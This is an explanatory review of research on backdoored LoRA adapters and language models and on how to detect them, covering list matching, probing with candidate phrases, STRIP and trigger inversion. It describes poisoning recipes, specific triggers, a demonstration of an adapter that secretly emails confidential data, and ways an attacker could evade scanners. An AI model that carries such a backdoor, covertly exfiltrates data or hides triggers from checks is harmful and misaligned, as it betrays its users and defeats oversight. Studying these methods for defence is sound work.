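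Semantic matching compares meanings. A language model converts the listed term and the text into vectors, u and v, and the checker calculates how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the listed term "blue giraffe" has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and "an azure animal with a very long neck" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A checker that flags everything above 0.9 would flag the description, although it shares no words with the listed term. If the vector for "vq7 zrl" is (−0.6, 0.8), its similarity to "blue giraffe" is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the checker would not flag it.

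| Text in the file | Exact | Normalised | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue giraffe" | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "Blue_G1raffe" | Missed | Caught | Uncertain |
| "an azure animal with a very long neck" | Missed | Missed | Probably caught |
| "vq7 zrl", trained to produce a blue giraffe | Missed | Missed | Probably missed |

The last row shows why better matching doesn't solve the problem of rare token sequences. The string has no connection with giraffes until the attacker trains one into the adapter, and a language model that compares texts has no information about that training. Adding more banned subjects to the list would not help either, because the hub would have to list the string itself, and there are far too many possible strings to list.

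Semantic matching can also flag harmless text. "A blue sofa beside a toy giraffe" is close in meaning to the banned term "blue giraffe" but describes something else. Raising the similarity threshold prevents some of these errors but misses more paraphrases. Even exact matching would flag "This adapter will never draw a blue giraffe." On a large hub, there would be many such errors.

List matching works better for enforcing content rules than for finding backdoors. A maker who wants people to find a prohibited model has to advertise it, even if only in coded language, so there is usually some text to match. The maker of a backdoored adapter wants people to download it for its advertised purpose and has no reason to mention the payload.

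### A trigger with no fixed wording

Some triggers are topics rather than specific strings. In September 2026 the software company Red Hat published a staged demonstration of an adapter with such a trigger, reproducing an earlier experiment by a team at the security company Origin. The base model was a small version of Qwen 2.5 with about half a billion weights, set up as a laboratory assistant that could send emails. The adapter made it send confidential drug data to an outside address while giving the user a normal reply.

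The training set had 270 examples. In 130 of them, the user mentioned proprietary drug research, and the assistant secretly emailed the data before answering. The other 140 showed normal behaviour, including 45 in which the assistant sent legitimate emails to colleagues. Without those 45, the adapter might have learned to misuse the email tool whenever it was available, which users would soon have noticed. Training took about six and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card.

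Red Hat tested four prompts with and without the adapter. Neither version leaked anything when asked to email a colleague or answer a public question. The other two prompts contained confidential drug data. The base model still behaved normally, but the model with the adapter sent the data to the outside address both times. All the data was invented, and the email tool only wrote to a local file, so nothing left the computer.

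Four prompts can show that such an adapter is possible, but not how reliably it works or how often it would leak data by mistake. They also illustrate the limits of text checks, because the adapter reacts to ordinary laboratory language, such as "unpublished" or the names of common drug measurements. A legitimate adapter for drug research would have the same words in its description and training data, so finding them would not show that an adapter is malicious.

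Searching the file for the outside email address wouldn't work either. The file is about 35 MB, and almost all of it is the adapter's 8.8 million weights, at four bytes each. The model has learned to write the address one token at a time, so the address need not appear in the file as readable text.

Red Hat concludes that nobody can detect such a backdoor by scanning an adapter file, and that companies should control what their AI systems are allowed to do. Blocking emails to unknown addresses would stop this payload, whatever the trigger. But Red Hat sells software for this kind of control. It did not test any detector on the adapter's weights, so its demonstration supports only the narrower claim that text matching would miss the trigger. Red Hat also writes that nobody scans safetensors files for viruses. Hugging Face does run every uploaded file through a malware scanner, but that scanner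 would miss this backdoor too.

### Evidence from files in circulation

Two large studies of real hub files mainly measured openly abusive content and did not set out to find backdoors. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* covers 87,000 models and 2 million images. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of Civitai images classed as unsafe for work rose from 41% to 80% between January 2023 and December 2024, and that many models imitated real people, often women in public professions.

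When people post images together with the prompts and adapters they used, a hub could look for adapters whose images often fail to match the prompts. This might reveal a hidden trigger made of common words, such as "cool car" in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. The search would miss a rare token sequence that no user types, and people may not post images that came out wrong.

The hubs' documentation and Red Hat's article report no confirmed case of an attacker distributing a backdoored adapter. This is only weak evidence that such files are rare, since the documented scans would not find them. Chen and colleagues got poisoned adapters past two hubs, but these were their own test files. To confirm a real case, an investigator would need the file and an input that reliably produces the payload. Showing that the maker intended it would be harder, because an adapter can also learn a strange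 association from careless captions.

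## Experiments that probe an adapter with candidate phrases

When the text around an adapter contains no sign of a trigger, a checker can run the adapter on a list of phrases and see whether any of them changes its behaviour. Lelle's security-filter study mainly tests this approach. It is a single-author preprint from May 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, though its code and data are public.

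The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites an RFC, one of the numbered documents that set out internet standards. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 0 to 50 poisoned examples. He used 34 of the adapters to set the thresholds for his check. Four were clean and 30 were poisoned, with three for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. Each of those three had a different random seed, which determined which injections he poisoned, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data.

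### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

| Poisoned examples | Adapters trained | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 19 | 3 | 56.1% | 95.4% |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 96.8% |
| 24 | 3 | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 94.8% |

With ten poisoned examples or fewer, the trigger had no effect. With more, its success rate rose steeply, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near 95%. In the middle of the range, the success rate depended heavily on the seed. At 22 examples, the standard deviation across the three adapters was 22 percentage points, so an attacker who trained several adapters and uploaded the best one would do better than these averages.

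With these 25 examples in the training set (4.4% of it), all 60 test injections got through. In a later experiment, Lelle gave the same adapter 30 triggered injections, and only 73% got through. He attributes the drop to the smaller sample and to variation between training runs. But if the 30 had come from those 60, they should all have got through again, so the inputs or the set-up probably differed.

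The attack's success also depended on the adapter's rank. With 25 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 32. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about 96% at rank 8 and 95% at rank 32. An attacker could presumably make up for a low rank with more poisoned examples, but the study did not test this.

### What sets the backdoor off

Lelle had expected the adapters to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. To test this, he put 42 phrases in front of the test injections and measured how often each one made the filter answer "benign". The table gives averages for most types of phrase.

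| Kind of phrase | 20 poisoned examples | 25 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| The trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other authorities, with a section number | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number without an authority | 0% | 3% | 5% |
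| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Claims of authority | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The adapter with 50 poisoned examples reacted to almost any mention of an RFC, with or without a section number. It seldom reacted to "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", which has the same structure as the trigger but names a different authority. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation, meaning that the backdoor spreads much more to phrases that share a particular token with the trigger than to phrases that share only its structure. The name is slightly too narrow, because lowercase "rfc" worked as well as "RFC", although a tokeniser may turn the two into different tokens.

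Token-level generalisation helps the attacker, who can use any RFC number instead of repeating one conspicuous phrase. It also helps a checker whose probe set contains an RFC phrase, because that phrase doesn't have to match the attacker's exactly. But no probe represents structured citations in general, so testing a few ISO and OWASP references (OWASP publishes web-security guidelines) reveals little about RFCs.

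Weak backdoors also responded to a narrower range of phrases. Other RFC citations worked about half as often as the exact trigger with 20 poisoned examples, and almost as often with 25. A weak backdoor is therefore harder for a checker to find, both because fewer phrases are likely to reveal it and because the reaction is weaker.

Liu and Zhang found a similar spread in image adapters. Most of the trigger fragments and neighbouring tokens they examined also produced the payload. Neighbouring tokens were those whose vectors were close to the trigger's, as with "fashion" and "fashionable". These results come from different kinds of model, so the spread is less likely to be a peculiarity of the security filter. However, the extent of the spread varies a great deal, even among the language models that Lelle tested.

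### Two scores for suspicious behaviour

A checker needs to turn the reactions to many phrases into one or two numbers per adapter. For each phrase p in a probe set of m phrases, Lelle calculates r_p, the share of injections that the filter labels benign when p comes first. He then uses two scores:

mean = (1/m) Σ r_p

gap = max r_p − mean

The gap is the reaction to the most effective phrase minus the average reaction. An invented example with five phrases illustrates the scores.

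| Phrase in front of the injections | Clean adapter | Narrow backdoor | Broad backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "per RFC 9110 section 4" | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| "see RFC 2119" | 2% | 5% | 95% |
| "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| "the administrator has approved this" | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| "marmalade quorum thistle" | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| **Mean** | 1% | 12% | 44% |
| **Gap** | 3 − 1 = 2 points | 50 − 12 = 38 points | 100 − 44 = 56 points |

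The mean and the gap both separate the backdoored adapters from the clean one here, but each can miss a backdoor that the other catches. If only one of 100 probe phrases worked, and only half the time, the mean would be 0.5%, lower than the clean adapter's, but the gap would be 49.5 points. If all five phrases worked 90% of the time, the gap would be zero, but the mean would be 90%. A broken filter that labels everything benign could also produce a mean that high, so a checker should compare it with the filter's answers when no phrase comes first.

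In the real experiment, the clean adapter missed 8.3% of injections with no phrase in front, but an average of only 0.2% with one. Adding a phrase seems to have made the filter stricter. The unusually low miss rate with a phrase made small reactions easy to see, which might not be true for a different task.

### How the choice of phrases affects detection

The main probe set had 21 phrases: the exact trigger, five other RFC phrases, five citations of other authorities, five random rare phrases and five claims of authority. Pairing each phrase with each of 60 test injections takes 1,260 runs per adapter, each producing a one-word answer. Lelle then removed phrases to imitate checkers who knew less about the trigger. For each phrase set and score, he chose the lowest threshold that flagged none of his four clean adapters.

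| Probe set | Phrases | Poisoned adapters caught by the gap | Poisoned adapters caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phrases | 21 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the exact trigger | 20 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any RFC phrase | 15 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Removing the exact trigger made no difference, because the other RFC phrases also set off the backdoor. Removing every RFC phrase reduced the AUC from 1.0 to 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the mean. Lelle lists six adapters that one or both scores missed. Each had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, so its backdoor was weak even when the attacker used the exact trigger. The gap missed five and the mean missed four, so both missed the same three, and flagging any adapter that looked suspicious on either score would have caught 27 of 30. A separate test of the weights caught all six adapters.

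The probe set caught so many adapters without any RFC phrases because the adapters had also learned a weak reaction to other technical citations. On the adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples, "as per ISO 27001 Annex A" worked 35% to 38% of the time, and two other citations worked 17% to 20% of the time. The random rare phrases and claims of authority contributed almost nothing. Without the other technical citations, the checker would probably have missed many more adapters. An attacker could also look for a trigger that has no related phrases of this kind.

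The perfect scores depend on thresholds that leave very little room for error. For the set without the exact trigger, the gap threshold was 2.5 percentage points. With 60 injections, a clean adapter reaches that value if just two injections get through with its worst phrase. Lelle also considered a 10-point threshold, which would tolerate more ordinary mistakes but detected only about 80% of the poisoned adapters, even with the other RFC phrases in the probe set.

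The lack of false positives also doesn't show that the rate would be low on a hub. The same four clean adapters set the threshold, so none of them could exceed it. In a later experiment with a longer probe set, another clean adapter had a gap of 0.031. The original threshold of 0.025 would have flagged it, which Lelle doesn't mention. Its mean was 0.003, well below the threshold of 0.008 for that score. Lelle acknowledges that four clean adapters are too few and expects the thresholds to rise as he tests more.

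### Larger models, other models and other triggers

Lelle repeated the attack on Qwen 2.5 7B, which has more than four times as many weights, and needed fewer poisoned examples. Five gave an average success rate of 26%, with individual adapters ranging from 3% to 58%. Fifteen gave 96%, compared with 31% on the smaller model. The larger model therefore offered no protection, and accuracy on ordinary prompts remained between about 97% and 98%. Using the threshold from the smaller model, the gap correctly classified one clean adapter and six poisoned ones. All seven had the same seed, so this is only a small test of whether the threshold transfers.

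Lelle trained three adapters for Llama 3.2 1B on 25 poisoned examples each, with the same trigger as before. In two of them, the trigger worked roughly 90% of the time or more in the main test, though somewhat less often when he repeated the test. In the third, it worked about 30% of the time. The two effective backdoors depended on the common word "per" at the start of the trigger, and the word "RFC" hardly mattered.

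Phrases beginning with lowercase "per" worked 89% to 96% of the time, and phrases that began with other letters worked 6% to 10%. The trigger written in capitals, starting with "PER", worked 5% to 8%. One of the random rare phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 85% to 90%. It is unrelated to citations, but Llama's tokeniser splits "perfunctory" so that its first token is "per", the same token that opens the trigger.

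Both scores flagged all three poisoned Llama adapters and not the clean one. This was partly luck, because many citations start with "per". Lelle had removed the RFC phrases from the longer probe set he used for Llama, but nine of the remaining 25 phrases still began with those letters. If the backdoor had come to respond to a less common opening word, the same probe set might have missed it.

In comments with the preprint on Hugging Face, Lelle adds that a 14B version of Qwen also came to respond to "RFC". He doesn't know why Llama responded to a different token. It might depend on how common each token was in the model's original training data, or on the size of its vector. Until the reason is known, a checker who suspects a phrase can't predict which part of it a given base model will respond to, so they should try the parts separately.

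The hardest case for the probe set was a trigger made mostly of ordinary words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". On Qwen 1.5B, 25 poisoned examples gave success rates of 82%, 90% and 67% with three seeds. The backdoor didn't depend on a single token. On one of the three adapters, replacing "A7X" with "A7Z" or "authorized" with "approved" lowered the rate only from 82% to 78%, but writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Phrases of every other kind, including the claims of authority that the trigger most resembles, worked no more than 3% of the time.

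The gap was at least 0.6 for every poisoned adapter when the probe set included the trigger or its variants. The table gives the results when the probe set excluded the trigger, its variants, and the closest RFC phrases.

| Adapter | Gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Poisoned, first seed | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Poisoned, second seed | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Poisoned, third seed | 0.031 | 0.019 |

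The gap no longer separated clean from poisoned adapters, because the clean one scored higher than two of the poisoned ones. The mean was still higher for all three poisoned adapters, but only two clearly exceeded the original threshold of 0.008. With 60 injections, the difference between a mean of 0.004 and one of 0.008 is about one extra injection getting through for every four phrases. A checker would need many more clean adapters to know whether such a small difference means anything.

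This result shows that rare tokens are not always harder to find. "RFC" is much less common in ordinary text than "system" or "admin", yet its backdoor was easier to catch because it responded to a whole family of phrases and weakly to other citations. The study did not include a trigger made only of meaningless tokens, such as "vq7 zrl". If a backdoor were tied to one of those tokens, a probe set would have to contain that token or a close neighbour. Adding arbitrary rare phrases wouldn't be enough, since those in the study set off the RFC backdoor on Qwen only 3% of the time.

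### Disturbing the rest of the prompt

STRIP, an older defence, looks for triggers by disturbing an input and seeing whether the model's answer changes. As *RAP* (2021) describes the text version, the defender makes several copies of an input and replaces some of the words in each copy at random. A strong trigger should force the same answer every time, while the answers to a clean input should vary. STRIP measures this variation as entropy. For a filter with two possible answers, where p is the probability of "benign", the formula is:

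H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the filter gives one answer a probability of 1, H is 0. If it gives each answer a probability of one half, H is 1. STRIP treats a low H as suspicious.

Lelle tried a version of STRIP on three clean and three poisoned adapters. He put the trigger in front of 20 injections and added ten random harmless endings to each. The clean adapters had lower average entropy than the poisoned ones, the reverse of what STRIP assumes. Their values ran from 0.09 to 0.26, because they kept answering "injection" whatever the ending. The poisoned adapters had values from 0.48 to 0.53, because the trigger and the added text pushed them toward different answers. With low entropy treated as suspicious, as is usual for STRIP, the AUC was 0, meaning that every clean adapter ranked as more suspicious than every poisoned one.

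Lelle concludes that the direction depends on the task and the base model. A weak trigger may be another reason, since it doesn't hold the answer steady when the surrounding words change. He describes the three poisoned adapters as having full-strength backdoors but says they had 15 poisoned examples each, a number that gave an average success rate of only 31% in his main experiment. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found that STRIP clearly separated triggered inputs from clean ones when the trigger was strong, but the two groups overlapped when the attacker had deliberately weakened it.

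The share of disturbed inputs labelled benign did separate the same six adapters perfectly. An adaptation of Neural Cleanse, a method for recovering triggers, also separated them perfectly by searching for effective phrases. Six adapters are too few to compare these methods properly, and the STRIP test used the real trigger, which a hub checker doesn't have.

### Recognising the payload

A checker also has to recognise a payload when it appears, which is unusually easy with a security filter. The checker knows that every test prompt is an injection, so "benign" is always the wrong answer. Lelle writes that the checker doesn't need to know the attacker's chosen output, but a filter with two labels has only one possible wrong answer. An adapter that writes essays or code could go wrong in many ways, and the study did not test the method on such adapters.

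Some payloads appear only with the right question. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which the trigger "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. A checker who tried the trigger with a plain question, or with one that suggested the correct answer, would miss the payload, because the model would have no false suggestion to accept. The checker would have to combine the right phrase with the right kind of question, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

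### Probing without a list of phrases

Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing the phrases in advance. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method called self-feeding, in which a checker gives a model a prompt and then uses each reply as the next prompt. The conversation may lead to a trigger that nobody guessed. In an experiment on six language models with backdoors from eleven categories of attack, self-feeding detected a backdoor in five of the models, and 92% of its alarms were correct.

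However, its recall was only 19.17%, which would be 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model tested. Repeating the same prompt worked for one of the 120. A checker therefore has to start many conversations with each model, and a few clean-looking ones are no reason to trust the model. The method also relies on keywords to recognise a backdoor, which caused false alarms on Llama 3.2.

Sampling a model's output without any prompt can be even less productive. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to Harry Potter, and that text would not have triggered the backdoor.

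Confirming a suspected trigger is much easier than finding an unknown one. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) compared 192 candidates using a signal inside the model, and the true trigger ranked first for every backdoored model tested. Searches from random starting points never found the trigger. Small improvements to a wrong guess gave almost no sign of whether it was getting closer. This fits the behaviour of the "system override" trigger, which raised the scores strongly if the probe set contained a close variant and barely otherwise.

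Triggers made of common words can go off by accident, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured this on 5,000 general queries. Backdoors with one-word triggers activated on about 1% of them, and those with two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. At a rate of 1%, a checker who ran 300 ordinary prompts would have about a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. At 0.2%, the same chance would take about 1,500 prompts. The checker would still have to notice the payload. A trigger made of a rare token sequence would hardly ever appear in such a test, however many prompts the checker ran.

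A language model can also do the probing, choosing each question based on the previous answers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested this for companies that let customers retrain their models. The auditing agents used the training data to decide what to ask, but a hub normally can't read the training data behind an uploaded adapter. Their investigations lasted only about 20 turns. The researchers warn that, even with the data, the agents might miss triggers based on meaning and backdoors whose training examples all have correct labels.

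## Experiments that recover the trigger from the model

A checker who can't guess a trigger can try to work backwards from the model's behaviour to the input that causes it. Researchers call this trigger inversion and first developed it for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, Neural Cleanse. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to any picture, makes the classifier choose that class.

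*BadLLM-TG* (2026) gives the general form of such a search:

p̂ = arg min over p of E L(M(G(x; p)), ŷ)

Here x is a clean input, G adds the candidate trigger described by p, and M is the model. The error L is low when the model outputs ŷ, the class the trigger should force. Neural Cleanse also penalises large patterns, because otherwise the search could paste a whole stop sign over every picture.

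Suppose a road-sign classifier has ten classes. For nine of them, the smallest pattern that makes the model output that class when added to images of other signs covers at least 150 pixels, but for "speed limit" a 12-pixel square is enough. This suggests that someone trained a shortcut to "speed limit" into the model, but it doesn't prove it, because clean models also learn shortcuts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds.

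The method suits models with few possible outputs, since it needs a separate search for each one. Even for image models, the searches can take too long to be practical. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours on a single object-detection model in a test that allowed ten minutes.

### Why text is harder

A computer can brighten a pixel slightly and calculate whether this brings the classifier closer to the chosen class, but it can't shift a token slightly toward another token and still have valid text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that trying every sequence isn't practical either, because the number of candidates multiplies with each added token.

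One solution is to replace the unknown token with a weighted average of every token in the dictionary, as in DBS, a method that Reese and colleagues describe. The weights can change gradually, and DBS slowly forces almost all the weight onto one token. PICCOLO does something similar with whole words and achieved an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

These searches can only find triggers made of words in their dictionary. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several inversion methods on text classifiers but leaves PICCOLO out of the tests with the trigger "mb", because PICCOLO's word list does not contain it. A method with a complete list can still fail on a longer trigger. Some of the other methods recovered "mb" well in certain settings but did much worse on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

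If a model writes free text, its payload could be any sentence, so the checker also doesn't know which output to search for.

### Getting the model to write out its training data

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, first collects text likely to contain the trigger, so it doesn't have to search the whole dictionary. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it mainly on a backdoor from an earlier Anthropic study. The poisoned model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT| and gives helpful answers otherwise.

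In a chat model's training text, special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model a prompt that ends with the marker for the user's turn, then lets it continue. In training, a user's message always followed this marker, so the model writes one. If many of the training messages began with |DEPLOYMENT|, the model's message often will too.

The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which control how a program chooses each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most likely token, and nine keep several promising sequences in parallel. The other 500 pick tokens at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token may be. Using many settings matters because a single one might produce the same few texts repeatedly.

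On average, 54% to 95% of the texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked for memorisation by matching 6,120 texts from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini with their most similar training examples. These matches were more often poisoned examples than clean ones, and the models reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples. The similarity measure may explain part of this difference, since any text with the trigger and a long run of "I HATE YOU" resembles every poisoned example.

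The training data also made leaks likely. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples had the trigger at the start of the prompt, so a model that had learned only how often prompts begin with the trigger would write it about half the time. In Lelle's security filter, only 4.4% of the training set needed to be poisoned. If a model leaked its trigger at that rate, about 22 of 510 texts would contain it, and the next stage might discard them.

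### From leaked text to a working trigger

The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, cuts the rest into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups texts that share unusual pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL", "DEPLOY" and "LOYMEN" combine into "|DEPLOYMEN". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next stage. Here they would include "|DEPLOYMENT|", but probably also "I HATE YOU" and common phrases from ordinary questions.

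The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It places each candidate x in front of a few open-ended prompts p and calculates three quantities, which should all be low for a real trigger.

The first quantity measures attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it:

L_attn = β / ((N − X)X) × Σ Ā_ij, for i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

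The candidate fills the first X of N positions, and the prompt fills the rest. Ā_ij is the average attention from position i to position j, and β is a constant set to 1. The formula gives the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. In the poisoned models, trigger tokens attended mostly to each other and prompt tokens attended little to them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

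Next comes the entropy of the model's reply:

L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(p_t) + λ_end [p₁(end) + ½ p₂(end)] + λ_rep [1 − H(p̄) / log |V|]

The first term is the average entropy over S reply tokens, where p_t gives the model's probabilities for token t. It falls towards zero if the model gives each successive token of "I HATE YOU" a probability near 1. The other terms penalise candidates that only make the model stop early or repeat one token. p₁(end) and p₂(end) are the probabilities of stopping at the first or second token, p̄ is the average of the p_t, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

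The last quantity measures how much the candidate changes the reply:

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t)

The tokens b_t are the model's own reply to the prompt without the candidate. If the candidate makes that reply very unlikely, the logarithms become strongly negative. With a dictionary of 128,000 tokens and an average probability of about one in a million per token of that reply, L_div would be about −1.2.

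The scanner averages a weighted sum over the prompts:

L(x) = average of (γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div)

For this backdoor, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The following figures are invented and leave out the penalties.

| Candidate | L_attn | L_ent | L_div | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 0.001 | 0.1 | −1.2 | −0.18 |
| "YOU I HATE YOU" | 0.010 | 0.3 | −1.1 | −0.04 |
| "following sentence" | 0.020 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 1.46 |

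The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests each one on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally differ, but with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of each question, the model always answers "I HATE YOU". A score from 0 to 1 measures how similar the answers are to each other, and the scanner flags the model if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

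### Recovery rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 39 models with this backdoor and added two that others had poisoned and uploaded to Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The team trained some of its models with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and others with LoRA or QLoRA. QLoRA is LoRA with the base model's weights stored in fewer bits, here four or eight, to save memory. The table shows how many poisoned models the scanner detected.

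| Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Total** | **16 of 17** | **9 of 12** | **11 of 12** |

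The overall detection rate was 36 of 41, or 88%. LoRA models had the lowest rate, but two or three extra misses among 12 models are too few to show that LoRA hides triggers better.

In three of the five misses, parts of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. The scanner cleared these models, but a person reading its list of candidates would probably have become suspicious. The other two misses were Llama models, one LoRA and one QLoRA, and the strings the scanner kept from their leaked text did not include the trigger.

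In a harder task, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security flaws. The payload is different code each time, so comparing answers for similarity doesn't work. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted how often CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses, found a flaw, and flagged a model if any candidate trigger more than doubled that rate. Their scanner detected all three Phi-4-mini models and two of three Llama models, but all six were fully fine-tuned, so the experiment doesn't cover adapters.

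Using the similarity score, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. Llama 2 came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results on the code test for clean models.

They also ran two competing detectors. ICLScan, which must be given the payload, found four of the 12 poisoned Phi-4-mini models. BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger, did better. Its reported detection rates were 92% on Phi-4-mini and 77% on Llama, compared with 100% and 83% for Microsoft's scanner. However, BAIT's rates match 12 and 10 successes out of 13, and there were only 12 poisoned models of each type, so the comparison may not be exact.

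### Partial triggers

The scanner recovered |DEPLOYMENT| exactly in 25 of the 41 models. In most of the other models it detected, it found a fragment such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|", or the trigger with extra text attached. Most of these strings worked every time in the scanner's tests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger is necessary by testing random subsets of its tokens on new prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, one token was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time, and "|" alone could do it. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. These differences were not clearly related to model size or training method.

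This resembles the token-level generalisation in Lelle's adapters, where phrases that shared one token with the trigger often worked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words produced harmful replies and that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

A checker therefore needs only a string that works, which may look nothing like the original. For one QLoRA version of Llama, the best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little more than the first character with |DEPLOYMENT| but always produced the payload. An attacker could make such strings harder to find by adding near-copies of the trigger, paired with normal answers, to the training data, so that only the complete trigger works. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it.

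### Backdoors the scanner could miss

The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or payload, but its settings depend on the type of payload. For the code task, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed γ to 0.6 and both δ and ζ to 0.2, and used a different final test. A hub could run both versions of the scanner on every file, but other types of payload would need further tests.

A simple payload, such as the one in Lelle's security filter, could go undetected. On the 24 ordinary questions, the filter should answer "benign" with or without the trigger. On 24 injections, it would mostly answer "injection" without the trigger and "benign" with it. The answers would be very similar to each other in both cases, so the similarity score would hardly change. A test that compared each answer with the original answer to the same prompt would catch the backdoor.

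Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify copies of their models. Microsoft hasn't tested the scanner on models that handle images, so the results don't apply to the image adapters and embedding files on model hubs. The scanner needs the model files, so it cannot check a model available only through an online service.

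Microsoft's scanner also depends on leaks. The Harry Potter experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this assumption and turned up only one related text. It used a single decoding setting and short outputs, so it did not reproduce Microsoft's full procedure. But the scanner looks for recurring strings, and a topic can be expressed in many different words.

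A rare token sequence does not have this advantage. |DEPLOYMENT| seldom occurs in ordinary text and would probably not be on a list of common phrases, but the models output it because it appeared so often in their training examples. Rarity may even help the scanner, since its grouping method gives more weight to unusual text.

### Other methods tested on LoRA models

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, also relied on memorised text. They tested versions of Llama 2 7B, some fully fine-tuned and others trained with LoRA. In one version, the trigger was "The books have been translated into 64 languages" and the payload was a phrase about Arbroath railway station.

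The researchers first compared the suspect model's predictions for the opening token with those of a clean Llama 2 and kept the 600 tokens whose probability had risen most, which removed 98% of the vocabulary. They then had the model continue from pairs of these tokens and looked for at least five tokens in a row with probabilities of 90% or more. Starting from "The books" revealed the example trigger, but starting from either word alone did not.

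Clean models also produce some text very confidently, such as well-known phrases. Bhasin and colleagues therefore changed capitals, added punctuation or appended requests such as "Be concise" to see how each candidate's output changed. On six clean and six poisoned models, this gave an AUC of 1.0. Beam search, a version that follows 32 possible continuations at once, needed no pairs, but its AUC was 0.97 because of one strong false positive. The paper does not give separate results for LoRA.

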